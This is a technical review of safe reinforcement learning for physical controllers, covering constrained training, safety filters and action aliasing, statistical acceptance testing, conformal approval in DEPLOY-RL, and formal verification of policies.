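Learning progress is a poor guide to when to ask about safety. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) tested a simulated robot arm that requested help only when it stopped improving. The arm learned to pick up a cube every time with half as many requests as an arm that always asked, but asking at random worked just as well. A policy that has found a dangerous shortcut may improve steadily, in which case this rule would never trigger a request for help.

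Evaluators should label some runs chosen at random, including ones that look familiar and safe. If they find no unsafe runs among 299 random ones, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of unsafe runs is below 1%, as long as the policy and operating conditions stay the same.

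## Training a controller whose actions are corrected

A filter determines which action reaches the plant. When it corrects an action, the reward that follows is for an action the policy didn't propose, so what the policy learns depends on how training handles the correction. Careful training teaches the policy to propose safe actions itself. Otherwise, the policy may need correction at every step or learn to propose unsafe actions that the filter wrongly passes.

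### Training without a filter

The usual way to train without a filter is to fold the cost into the reward with an adjustable multiplier λ. The program improves the policy's score on

expected reward − λ × expected cost

and then updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d))

Here d is the budget and η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under budget, so designers don't have to guess the right penalty in advance.

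But only violations can raise λ. Suppose the tank initially overflows on one fill in five, the budget allows one overflow in a hundred fills, η is 5, and the policy starts to avoid overflows once λ reaches 10. Each update adds 5 × (0.20 − 0.01) = 0.95 to λ, so λ takes 11 updates to reach 10. With 100 fills per update, the tank overflows about 220 times during those updates. A larger η shortens this phase but can make λ overshoot, and the policy may then stop filling the tank at all.

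With a budget of zero, the overshoot is permanent, because measured cost can't be negative and so λ can never fall again (Kanwar, Wagner and Ong, 2026). Their paper, *SB-TRPO*, also describes a problem with an older method, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which at each update considers only policies close to the current one. CPO picks the policy with the highest reward among those that meet the budget, and if none does, it takes a step that only reduces the cost. With a zero budget, it tends to end up with a cautious policy that achieves almost nothing, because any improvement would first require a small rise in cost, which CPO doesn't allow.

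SB-TRPO asks for less. It calculates how much the best possible small step would reduce the cost and demands only a fixed fraction of that, 75% in the main tests. The rest of the step goes towards reward. Suppose the most cost-reducing step would cut the predicted cost by 4, and the most rewarding step would raise it by 2. The update has to cut the cost by 3, so the program mixes the two steps with a weight μ on the cost-reducing one:

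(1 − μ) × 2 + μ × (−4) = −3, which gives μ = 5/6

Kanwar and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated tasks from Safety Gymnasium with a zero budget. At the end of training, between 47% and 100% of episodes had no violation, depending on the task. The lowest share was on a task in which a robot has to press buttons among hazards. There, 76% of CPO's episodes were safe, but its average reward was −3.2, compared with 1.9 for SB-TRPO. SB-TRPO balanced reward and safety best of the methods tested, but it still broke a limit in about half the episodes of the button task, which is far from a hard guarantee.

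Each of these training runs had 20 million steps. Running the 0.59-second grid check at every step would take 137 days per run. Methods that limit an average don't need to check every step. They can check a random tenth of the steps and multiply the total by ten, which takes about two weeks and gives an estimate that is still right on average. However, the estimate becomes very noisy when violations are rare.

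### Two places for the filter

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a policy network, which chooses actions, alongside a value network, which estimates the total reward that will follow an action. They adjust the policy to increase the estimated value. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to fit a projection filter into this scheme.

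If the filter is treated as part of the environment, the learning algorithm doesn't need to change. It proposes an action and receives a reward and a new state, and the value network learns to predict the return from each proposed action, whether or not the filter corrects it.

If the filter is part of the policy, it acts as the network's last layer, and the value network learns about executed actions rather than proposed ones. To update the policy, the program also has to calculate how a small change in the proposed action would change the executed action. That means differentiating through the projection, which is itself an optimisation problem.

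The actions recorded for training must match how the policy update treats the filter. If the program records only the executed actions but updates the policy as though there were no filter, the value network has no data on the unsafe actions that the policy proposes, so its estimates for them are unreliable.

A given proposal leads to the same executed action in both arrangements, so the best achievable reward is the same. Markgraf and colleagues prove this for convex safe sets, in which every unsafe action has a single nearest safe one. The arrangements differ in how easily training finds the best policy.

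### When two proposals become one action

Suppose actions up to 0.3 are safe, the best action is 0.2, and executing action a earns a reward of −(a − 0.2)². The filter changes proposals of 0.5 and 0.9 to 0.3, so both earn −0.01. Proposing 0.2 would earn 0, but because the two rewards are equal, they don't indicate that a lower proposal would be better.

If the filter is treated as part of the environment, an accurate value network assigns −0.01 to every proposal above 0.3. Its slope there is zero, so a policy that proposes 0.5 keeps proposing 0.5. If the filter is treated as part of the policy, the value network has a nonzero slope at 0.3, because a smaller executed action would earn more reward. But the policy's gradient is that slope multiplied by the rate at which the executed action changes with the proposal. This rate is zero above 0.3, so the policy again doesn't change.

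Markgraf and colleagues call the effect *action aliasing*. When an action has several components, only the part of the training signal perpendicular to the safe set's boundary is lost, so the policy can still learn to move its actions along the boundary. At a corner of the safe set, more of the signal is lost.

The problem is usually milder with the filter in the environment. A real value network is never perfectly accurate, and the smooth curve it fits often has a slight slope above 0.3. Random exploration helps shape that curve. If proposals scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, about 16% of them fall below 0.3, and most of these earn more than −0.01. With the filter in the policy, the geometry of the projection makes the gradient zero, however accurate the value network is.

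This comparison applies to policies that output a single action for each state. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both arrangements produce identical updates for algorithms that draw the action from a probability distribution and estimate only the value of states.

### Restoring the signal

The common remedy is to subtract a penalty for each correction from the reward:

w × (proposal − executed action)²

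With w = 1, a proposal of 0.5 now gets a reward of −0.05 and a proposal of 0.9 gets −0.37, so the rewards indicate which way to change the policy. The penalty needs no extra checks, because the program already has both the proposed and the corrected action. In principle, the penalty doesn't change the best policy, since a policy that proposes only safe actions incurs none. But random exploration near a limit sometimes crosses it, and a large w can push the policy away from the limit even when the best action lies there.

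When the filter is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward can't fix the projection's zero gradient. Earlier work therefore adds the size of the correction directly to the policy's training loss. This pulls proposals towards the boundary of the safe set but no further, because the extra loss is zero once the proposal is safe. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second value network that predicts all future corrections. This network can move the policy into the interior of the safe set if that will avoid later corrections.

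They tested the variants on a pendulum, a simulated quadrotor, an obstacle course and a building with a battery and a heat pump. The table shows average returns for policies that output a single action (closer to zero is better). The columns with remedies use whichever weight did best on each task, so they somewhat overstate how well the remedies work.

| Task | Filter in environment | With penalty | Filter in policy | With the better remedy | Training time, filter in policy |
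|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 | 5.5–6.0× |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 | 9.0–12.0× |
| Obstacle course | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | 3.6–3.7× |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 | 12.3–12.5× |

Putting the filter in the policy without a remedy was clearly worse than the other arrangement on three of the four tasks, and some training runs never converged. Adding a remedy made it match or beat the other arrangement on all four tasks, but training took 4 to 12 times as long. Most of the extra time goes into differentiating the projection.

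The weight w must be chosen carefully. Without a penalty, an algorithm with random actions had a return of −177 on the pendulum and 170 corrections per episode. A weight of 0.5 improved the return to −25 and almost eliminated the corrections, but with a weight of 2 the return fell back to −156. On the obstacle course, where the best route runs close to the obstacles, every weight made this algorithm perform worse.

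When a check is resource-intensive, the filter usually has to be treated as part of the environment because the check can't be differentiated. A long simulation that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" has no derivative to calculate, and neither does a laboratory result. A learned filter is easier to differentiate, but this gives the derivative of the network rather than of the check it imitates.

### Differentiating the simulator as well

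Some simulators are differentiable too, so a program can calculate directly how the reward changes with each action. Standard algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and SAC (soft actor-critic) estimate this from sampled actions and rewards. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) combines a differentiable simulator with a safety filter that confines the policy to a verified safe set throughout training.

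Projection blocks part of the gradient here as well, so they also tried a *ray mask*, which pulls every action towards the centre of the safe set. Suppose actions range from 0 to 1 and those up to 0.3 are safe, so the centre is 0.15. The mask squeezes the range from 0.15 to 1 into 0.15 to 0.3. A proposal of 0.5 becomes 0.21 and one of 0.9 becomes 0.28, so different proposals have different results. However, the mask also changes safe actions. For example, 0.3 becomes 0.18.

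These are the average returns after training with the projection filter:

| Task | Analytic gradients | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −8 | −10 | −1,083 |
| Quadrotor | −333 | −402 | −338 |
| Building energy | −89,167 | −2,293 | −150,179 |

The averages leave out runs that got stuck, which were two of ten for analytic gradients on the pendulum and three of ten for PPO on the energy task. The pendulum has only one action variable, so projection can remove the entire gradient. With the ray mask, no pendulum run got stuck, and the quadrotor's return with analytic gradients improved to −251, compared with −157 without any filter. Adding the size of the correction to the loss brought the projection filter roughly level with unfiltered training.

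Analytic gradients also needed fewer simulated steps than PPO on the pendulum and the quadrotor, with about 23,000 compared with 80,000 on the pendulum. The saving would matter if every step needed a full check. On the energy task, random weather and demand probably made the gradients unreliable. The filter helped PPO considerably on the two balancing tasks, where staying safe and earning reward are much the same goal. PPO's pendulum return was −596 without a filter and −10 with one.

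Training with the projection filter took 4.5 to 5.1 times as long as unfiltered training, and training with the ray mask took 7.5 to 9.9 times as long. Both filters solve small, well-behaved optimisation problems, so a filter that has to run a slow simulation would add far more time.

### What filtered training can achieve in theory

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that a perfect filter does not limit how good a policy can become, although many researchers have assumed that filters do. A perfect filter always outputs an action that keeps the system in the largest possible safe set, and it leaves a proposed action unchanged if that action already does so.

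A perfect filter leaves every safe policy unaltered, so filtered training can still find the best one. With the filter, any policy is safe and so can't achieve a higher reward than the best safe policy. The optimal reward in the filtered environment therefore equals the reward of the best safe policy in the real one. If training ends within some distance of the optimal reward in the filtered environment, the policy and filter together are within the same distance of the best safe policy's reward in the real environment.

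The theorem requires that every episode starts in the safe set, that the plant and the rewards don't change over time, and that the rewards are bounded. The same filter must also stay on during operation. Safety here means that a violation has zero probability, so if random disturbances can be arbitrarily large, the safe set may be empty, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

The filter must also be valid and as permissive as possible, which is difficult to achieve together. Clement and colleagues' verified filter for the cart and pole covered only about 45% of the safe states. Training with such a filter can do no better than the best policy within the covered states. A filter that misses violations can let the policy leave the safe set.

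Action aliasing doesn't contradict the theorem. The proof shows that if an algorithm converges on ordinary problems, it also converges on the filtered one. When a policy is stuck at 0.5, the algorithm has failed to converge to the optimum. The theorem doesn't cover how long training takes.

In the accompanying Safety Gymnasium experiments, the simulating filter prevented every violation, while the learned filter allowed some. A simulated car had to reach a goal between pillars in one task and drive fast around a circle inside a square wall in the other. On the circle task, training with the simulating filter was faster and ended with a higher reward than training without a filter. Driving fast near the wall often ends in a collision, and the filter prevented those wasted attempts. On the goal task, where many routes avoid the obstacles anyway, the filter made little difference to the final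 reward.

Neither tested filter was perfect in the theorem's sense, because both relied on a fallback policy learned by a neural network. The results show that a good approximate filter need not reduce the reward. The violation counts leave out the filter's earlier training in the simulator.

### Adding the filter afterwards

Running the filter only in operation avoids every check during training, which would save 6.8 days per million steps in the grid example. The risk is that the policy learns to depend on actions that the filter will block.

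*Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a simulated warehouse robot. A *behaviour tree*, a set of rules that switches between controllers, determined when the robot would move, grasp or place an item. The constraints forbade actions that would bring the robot too close to a forklift or undo earlier progress, such as dropping the item on the way. A learned filter estimated which actions would lead to a violation and removed them from the available options. Each row covers 1,000 test episodes.

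| Training | Filter in the test | Success | Ran out of time | Episodes in which the robot lost the item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | Off | 78% | 3% | 54.6% |
| No constraints | On | 44% | 31% | 0.2% |
| Penalty for violations | Off | 83% | 1% | 13.8% |
| Penalty for violations | On | 82% | 1% | 1.1% |
| Filter on | On | 93% | 0% | 0% |

Adding the filter after training stopped the robot from losing items but nearly halved its success rate. Rietz and colleagues explain that a placing controller may learn to finish by dropping the item from too high. Once the filter blocks that action, the controller has no other way to finish and repeats the attempt until time runs out.

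The policy trained with penalties performed almost as well with the filter on, presumably because it had already learned to avoid most of the blocked actions. Adding a filter after training therefore does little harm if it rarely has to act. Training with the filter on still gave the best result, and the placing controller needed about 13 million steps instead of 22 million because it had fewer actions to explore. Even then, the robot came too close to the forklift in 19% of episodes, so the learned filter clearly missed some dangers or acted too late.

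These results suggest that when the full check is slow, the program could train with a penalty or a fast approximate filter for most of the run and use the full check only for the last part. On the 59-line grid, 100,000 steps with one full check each would take 16 hours. If the policy still needs frequent corrections at the end of the run, it needs more training with the full check.

### How a policy finds the filter's mistakes

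Training pushes the policy toward the actions that earn the most reward, and these may include unsafe actions that the filter misses. Suppose that in a certain state one safe action earns 1 and a hundred unsafe actions earn 2 each. The filter replaces 99 of the unsafe actions with the safe one but misses the last. A policy that chooses at random violates the constraint about 1% of the time. After training, the policy always chooses the missed action and violates the constraint every time, even though the filter still catches 99% of the unsafe actions.

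The miss rate that engineers measure before training can be far too low, because training moves the policy away from the actions in the test data.

If a violation ends the episode or brings a large penalty, the policy also learns to avoid unsafe actions that the filter misses. This works when a car hits a wall, but not for the N−1 criterion, because an action that violates the criterion has no visible effect in the simulation unless a line then fails. A grid policy could therefore settle on such actions unnoticed.

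Existing experiments give some indication of the size of the effect but don't isolate it. The violation counts for the learned filter on Safety Gymnasium don't distinguish violations that training encouraged from those that would have happened anyway. Sue and colleagues' filter stopped every violation by a random policy but missed some by a trained one. The miss rate therefore depends on the policy, though a policy can also encounter a filter's errors by chance.

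Engineers can measure the effect by running the full check on a random sample of passed actions, both early and late in training. On the grid, 3,000 checks take half an hour. If none of the 3,000 actions is unsafe, the share of unsafe actions among all those passed is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. If that share grows during training, the policy is probably learning to choose unsafe actions that the filter passes. The unsafe actions found this way are the most useful new training examples for the filter. Sampling has to continue after the filter is retrained, because the policy may learn to use its remaining errors.

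### Starting from a safe policy

When training has to take place on the real plant, it helps to begin with a policy that is already safe, even if it performs poorly. SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, uses such a conservative policy as its fallback. Engineers can train one in a simulator or from old operating data. At each step, SOOPER lets the new policy act only if

cost so far + γᵗ × Q(s, a) < d

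where Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action a and then following the conservative policy. With a budget of 10 and 6 already spent, and ignoring the discount, an action with an estimate of 3 goes ahead. With an estimate of 5, the conservative policy takes over.

Finding the exact worst case would require searching every model of the plant that fits the data. SOOPER instead adds a penalty to the cost wherever its learned model is uncertain. As measurements accumulate, the uncertainty shrinks and the new policy can act more often.

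Each simulated training run ends when the conservative policy would take over, and the new policy receives as reward a pessimistic estimate of what the conservative policy would have earned from there. Proposals of 0.5 and 0.9 still earn the same reward if both trigger a takeover, but any safe proposal that leads to a better result now earns more than either. Training therefore discourages takeovers without needing a multiplier.

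The safety theorem limits the expected cost in every episode of learning, with high probability. Like the ETH guarantee, it limits only the expected cost. It assumes that the conservative policy meets the budget under every initially plausible model, that the plant responds smoothly, and that the learned model's uncertainty estimates are correct. The simulated runs also need a cost value at every step, which is a problem if only a slow check can supply it.

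### Updating a policy in service

A controller may need further training after it enters operation, for instance because demand has changed. If a valid filter stays on, engineers can update the policy freely, but they still have to watch performance because the new policy may need more corrections than the old one.

A policy that relies on a safety proof instead of a filter is harder to update, because changing the weights can invalidate the proof. Limiting the size of the update can keep the proof valid. Suppose the proof shows that in every state of the safe set, the policy's action is at least 0.05 away from the nearest unsafe action. An update is then safe if it changes the action by no more than 0.05 in each of those states. For a policy of the form action = w × x + b, with x between 0 and 2, changing w by up to 0.02 and b by up to 0.01 stays within that limit.

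For a neural network, a program has to bound the change in the output over all states, and the bound may be so loose that it permits only tiny updates. Engineers must also compare each new version with the one they proved safe, because ten small updates can add up to a large one. If the plant has changed, the distance of 0.05 may no longer be right.

The step-size limit in methods such as SB-TRPO doesn't serve this purpose, because in practice it restricts the average change over the states visited in recent runs. The action in a rarely visited state can still change a lot.

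### What to log during training

The program should store both the proposed and the executed action at every step. The *intervention rate*, the share of steps at which the filter changes the action, shows whether the policy is learning to act safely by itself. In Markgraf and colleagues' quadrotor test with the filter in the environment, the filter corrected a policy trained without a penalty about 194 times per episode, apparently at almost every step. Training with the strongest penalty reduced this to 46 and improved the return.

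A low intervention rate can mean that the policy is too cautious. On the building-energy task, a penalty weight of 1 eliminated corrections, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1, probably because the policy kept the system further from the limits than necessary. If interventions and reward fall together, a smaller penalty is worth trying.

The size of the corrections helps to interpret a high correction rate. A policy that proposes 0.31 where the limit is 0.3 needs a correction every time, but it hardly matters, whereas a policy that proposes 0.9 would behave very differently if the filter failed. Plotting the average and the largest correction separately shows whether there are a few large corrections among many small ones.

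A separate log should record each violation and whether the filter passed the action, changed it, or had already handed over to the fallback controller. A violation after a passed action suggests that the filter failed to detect it, while the other two cases suggest a fault in the correction or the fallback controller. When violations can't be observed directly, as under the N−1 criterion, the log has to rely on random full checks of the constraints.

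The number of full checks per step should be reported with these figures, because corrections can multiply it. On the grid, a proposal that passes needs one check. If the filter has to check twenty more candidates after each rejection, a policy with an intervention rate of 30% averages seven checks per step, and a million steps take 48 days. Reducing the rate to 5% would cut this to two checks per step and about two weeks.

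## Testing a trained controller before deployment

Test runs are usually the main evidence for deciding whether a trained controller may run the plant. They should cover the complete controller, with its filter and fallback switched on.

### What a clean record proves

If a controller fails in a fraction p of runs and the runs are independent, n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually rule out any p for which this probability is below 5%, which leaves

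p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.

After 100 runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 2.95%. A controller that overflows the tank on 3% of fills would pass a 100-fill test about one time in 20. The five Particle World policies with provable faults all completed 100 trials without a failure.

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. If each run simulated a month on the 59-line grid, with the 0.59-second check at every step, the runs would take about 450 years of computing. Raising the confidence to 99% requires only about 50% more runs.

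A controller can also pass with some failures if the test is longer. To show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence, testers need 45 runs with no failures or 77 runs with at most one. They have to choose the plan before testing, because if they plan 45 runs, see one failure and then extend the test to 77, the controller gets two chances to pass and the confidence falls to about 85%.

Testing many candidates weakens the evidence from a passed test. If engineers train 20 controllers that each fail in 3% of runs, the chance that at least one completes 100 test runs without a failure is 62%. Dividing the permitted 5% error by 20 corrects for this, but raises the number of clean runs each candidate needs from 99 to 197. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) raises the related problem that developers may have tuned a system specifically to pass the test.

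### An acceptance test for a sealed policy

A plant operator may receive a policy from a vendor who won't reveal its code or training. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes an acceptance test for this case. A run counts as a failure if the policy exceeds its safety budget or doesn't complete its task. Without the second condition, a policy could avoid violations by ending every run early.

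Researchers tested 12 policies, trained with four algorithms on three simulated robot tasks, and ran each for 10,000 episodes. A policy passed if the upper confidence limit on its failure rate was at most 5%. Only two passed. A policy for a simulated car failed in 4.6% of episodes and still didn't pass, because its upper limit was 5.1%.

One of the two successful policies steered a small robot to a goal and failed in 2.9% of episodes. Adding 10% noise to its actuators made almost no difference. Adding the same noise to its sensors as well raised the failure rate to 68%. The 10,000 episodes with perfect sensors therefore provided almost no evidence of how the policy would perform with noisy ones.

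The result also applies only to the network tested. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) found that some training runs on selected data produced unsafe policies for no reason visible in advance. Each statistic available before operation explained only about a tenth of the variation in cost.

### When conditions drift

The 3/n formula assumes that runs are independent, that each has the same chance of failure, and that the tests resemble later operation. All three assumptions can fail in a real plant.

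*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives several reasons why failures cluster. A failure-causing input tends to be followed by similar inputs, a first failure can corrupt the software's internal state, and operating conditions can become steadily more stressful. Suppose engineers test a grid controller 100 times over ten days without a failure, but success depends entirely on the day's weather. They then have ten independent observations instead of 100, and the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure probability is 26% instead of 3%.

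Test runs without failures can reduce an assessor's confidence in a system. Salako and Zhao show that this happens when the assessor starts with too little confidence in the system and suspects that its runs are correlated. A long record without failures is then also consistent with an unreliable system whose failures come in rare, long clusters.

A change of season can make test results misleading even if every run is independent. For example, a controller might fail on 20% of heavy-load days and never otherwise. If heavy load occurs on 2% of days in spring, the overall failure rate is 0.4%, and there is a 30% chance of seeing no failures in 300 test days. Engineers who saw none would conclude that the failure rate is below 1%, but in winter, with heavy load on 15% of days, the rate would be 3%.

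Testing heavy-load days separately would almost certainly reveal the problem, since the chance of 59 clean days in a row is about one in 500,000. But this only works if the engineers already suspect that heavy load matters.

### Searching near the failure boundary

When engineers don't know which conditions cause failures, a program can search for them. It fits a Gaussian process to the tests so far, which predicts a performance score μ and an uncertainty σ for every combination of conditions, such as sensor noise and valve delay. If scores below h count as failures, a common rule runs the next test where

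−|μ − h| + βσ

is highest. The first term favours conditions near the predicted boundary between success and failure, and the second favours conditions the program knows little about. Specialists call this the *straddle rule*.

Searching for the boundary doesn't always take fewer tests than random sampling. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026) found that the two methods needed similar numbers of tests, although boundary tests tended to misclassify fewer states.

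The 3/n formula doesn't apply directly to tests chosen this way, because they over-represent difficult conditions. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by weighting each result by the condition's probability in normal operation divided by its probability in the test plan.

Suppose all failures lie in a region that contains 1% of normal conditions, and the controller fails in a fifth of that region. The true failure rate is 0.2%. Engineers draw half of 1,000 tests from the region and half from the full range of normal conditions, so about 505 tests fall in the region and about 101 fail. The raw failure rate is about 10%. The tests sample the region 50.5 times as often as it occurs normally, so engineers weight each failure by 1/50.5, which gives a corrected estimate of 0.2%.

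The upper confidence limit is

estimate + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

where N is the number of tests, V the variance of the weighted results, W the largest possible weight (2 in this example) and β now the permitted error. With 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, the last term alone adds 1.7 percentage points, for a limit of 2.0%. A thousand random tests with two failures would give a limit of 0.63%. The weighted method overtakes random testing only at somewhat under 100,000 tests.

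In the experiments, the benefit of weighting also depended on the problem. For a simulated cruise control that failed in 0.845% of cases, the weighted limit approached the true rate much faster than the limit from random tests. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, the true rate was about 1.37%, and a million runs gave limits of 1.38% with weighting and 1.43% without. The program's map of the quadrotor's failure region had missed some failures.

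Tests near the boundary of the safe region may be more useful for improving a controller than for certifying it. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) computes a strict and a lenient estimate of the safe region and retrains the policy on states between the two. On a cart-and-pole task, the bounds on the probability of a violation fell from 21–48% to 10–15%, compared with 21–43% after ordinary further training.

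### How DEPLOY-RL reaches a decision

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek et al., 2026) combines boundary tests with a rule for approving policies in continuous industrial processes. The operator first writes a *deployment contract*, which specifies how likely each operating condition is, the highest acceptable failure rate (5% in the experiments), and a conventional controller to use if the policy isn't approved.

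Each simulated run gets a score of

1 − (0.5 × violation rate + 0.3 × tail risk + 0.2 × recovery time as a share of the run)

Tail risk measures how bad the worst outcomes are. A run fails if it scores below 0.8. The score is a weighted sum, so a run with a violation rate of 10%, a tail risk of 0.3 and a recovery time of 20% scores 0.82 and counts as a success. An operator with a hard limit would need a stricter definition of success.

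The procedure then has four steps:

1. A boundary search tests the policy with the straddle rule plus a third term, γw, where w measures how common a condition is under the contract. Near-boundary conditions that hardly ever occur therefore get less attention.
2. A small neural network, trained on 200 other policies, turns a summary of the search into a predicted risk p̂ between 0 and 1.
3. A calibration step calculates a correction q for the network's errors.
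4. The program approves the policy if p̂ + q is at most 0.05 and rejects it if p̂ alone is above 0.05. Otherwise it abstains, and the conventional controller runs the plant.

With the published settings, the third term in the search can reach 10, while the other two stay between about −1 and 2, so the search may sometimes favor common conditions over those near the boundary.

Calibration uses 500 further policies. The program runs each in fresh conditions drawn from the contract and labels it unsafe (y = 1) if more than 5% of its runs fail, and safe (y = 0) otherwise. Each policy then gets an error score of

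s = max(0, y − p̂)

A safe policy always scores 0, and an unsafe policy scores higher the safer the network predicted it to be. The correction q is the 451st smallest of the 500 scores.

This is *conformal calibration*, which needs no assumption about how the network works. If the new policy comes from the same source as the other 500, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 501. The chance that its score exceeds q, the 451st smallest of the other scores, is therefore at most 50/501, or just under 10%. The program approves a policy only if p̂ is at most 0.05 − q, so an unsafe policy that it approves has a score, 1 − p̂, of at least 0.95 + q, which exceeds q. So at most 10% of policies are both approved and unsafe.

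### Results of DEPLOY-RL

The tests used a simulated paper machine and the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant with 52 measured variables. The table compares the methods after adjusting each to 85% coverage, meaning that it gives a definite decision on 85% of policies.

| Search method | Simulated runs in the search | Approved policies that fail |
|---|---|---|
| DEPLOY-RL | 152 | 4.8% |
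| Straddle rule | 185 | 7.2% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 280 | 8.8% |
| Ensemble of networks | 320 | 8.2% |

At its own setting, DEPLOY-RL had 4.4% false approvals and 88.6% coverage. Removing abstention raised false approvals the most, to 16.4%, compared with 12.0% without the boundary search and 8.2% without the contract weights.

The results depend heavily on an accurate contract. When operating conditions differed from it by 10%, the share of approvals that were false rose to 7.2%, and at 30% it rose to 19.4%. Regular recalibration reduced the rate at 30% to 9.2%. All these results come from simulation. Jang and colleagues recommend checking the simulator against the plant and running the policy in the background, without control of the plant, before relying on an approval.

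### What the 10% guarantee covers

The guarantee limits the share of all policies that are both approved and unsafe, whereas the reported 4.4% is the share of approved policies that fail. If the program approved 200 of 1,000 policies and 100 of those were unsafe, the guarantee would hold, exactly at its limit, even though half of the approved policies were unsafe.

*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) defines both quantities. The first suits an organisation with a fixed limit on total risk, and the second suits one that wants to deploy only low-risk cases. Someone who signs off a single controller will usually care about the second. The paper gives a method that bounds it, but DEPLOY-RL doesn't use that method.

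Coverage is also easy to misread because it counts both approvals and rejections. A program that rejected everything would have 100% coverage and no false approvals, so the 88.6% coverage doesn't measure how many usable policies the program approved.

The correction can also block every approval. Since p̂ can't be negative, no policy can pass if q exceeds 0.05, which happens once 50 of the 500 calibration policies are unsafe and have a predicted risk below 0.95. Even accurate estimates of the failure rate could cause this, because an unsafe policy that fails in 8% of runs and has a predicted risk of 0.08 gets an error score of 0.92. For any policy to pass, the network therefore has to output a value close to 1 for nearly every unsafe policy, however small its failure rate.

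Calibration also assumes that the new policy resembles the old ones. Jang and colleagues trained their old policies using 18 combinations of settings, with 28 random seeds each. That group doesn't include policies from another algorithm or the best of fifty attempts, which is what engineers would normally submit.

The 152 runs cover only the boundary search for one policy. Labelling 500 calibration policies with 500 runs each takes another 250,000 runs. If every step of a 480-step run needed the 0.59-second grid check, the search would take 12 hours and the labelling more than two years.

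For a 5% limit, randomly testing the one policy may be simpler. If it fails no more than twice in 152 random runs under the contract, its failure rate is below 5% with over 95% confidence, and the test requires no other policies. However, a policy with a true failure rate of 3% would pass only about one time in six. DEPLOY-RL might approve more of these borderline policies, and its search also shows where they fail.

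### Proving properties of the finished policy

Formal verification covers every input in a region, including those that tests would miss. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes proofs about a single decision from proofs about everything that follows it.

For a single decision, a verifier calculates the range of outputs that a set of inputs can produce. Take a tiny policy for the tank, where x is the level as a share of the limit:

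h = max(0, 2x − 1), score for closing the valve = h, score for opening it = 0.5h + 0.1

The policy takes the action with the higher score. Engineers want to prove that it never opens the valve when the tank is at least three-quarters full. For x between 0.75 and 1, h lies between 0.5 and 1, so the score for closing is between 0.5 and 1 and the score for opening is between 0.35 and 0.6. These ranges overlap, and the verifier treats the two scores as if they could vary separately, so the proof fails even though closing always scores higher.

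The verifier then splits the inputs at 0.85. In the lower part, closing scores at least 0.5 and opening at most 0.45. In the upper part, closing scores at least 0.7 and opening at most 0.6. Closing scores higher than opening in both parts, which proves the property. In a large network, the number of splits can grow exponentially, and the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

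Faster methods give less certain results. On one aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, finding every unsafe input took 6,352 seconds. The sampling program ε-ProVe found about 90% of them in 0.65 seconds, with an error of 0.02%.

A proof about single decisions doesn't show that the tank never overflows, because the policy might still start to close the valve too late. To rule this out, the verifier has to follow the policy and a model of the plant together over many steps. The ranges it computes tend to widen at each step until they are too loose to prove anything. Marzari and colleagues report that these longer proofs have no standard benchmarks, and that most methods assume an accurate model of the plant. Policies with memory are even harder to verify, because the verifier must also determine which memory states the policy could actually reach.

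### A structured safety argument

Neither tests nor proofs show whether the engineers chose the right requirements. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, address this with AMLAS-RL, a procedure that builds a written safety argument during development. It has six stages:

1. Define what the whole system must do to be safe.
2. Translate this into requirements for the policy.
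3. Plan the training, the developers' tests and a separate verification.
4. Train the policy and run the developers' tests.
5. Carry out the separate verification.
6. Test the policy as part of the complete system.

Each stage produces documents that link a requirement to its evidence. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers don't see it, so they can't tune the policy to pass. If a stage fails, the engineers return to an earlier one.

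The example is a simulated delivery vehicle. In at least 60% of missions, it must reach its goal before its energy runs out. It may spend no more than 20 time steps in hazardous zones and may hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions.

| Test | Reached goal | Average time in hazardous zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, 1,000 random trials | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verification team, 500 random trials | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
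| Model checking | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |
| Verification team, 250 trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

The policy met every requirement until the verification team started it 20 to 30 cm from the obstacle, where it failed the first two. Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the planning stage. The model checking had not revealed the problem. It used a simplified model built from 5,000 more runs of the same policy and calculated only overall averages.

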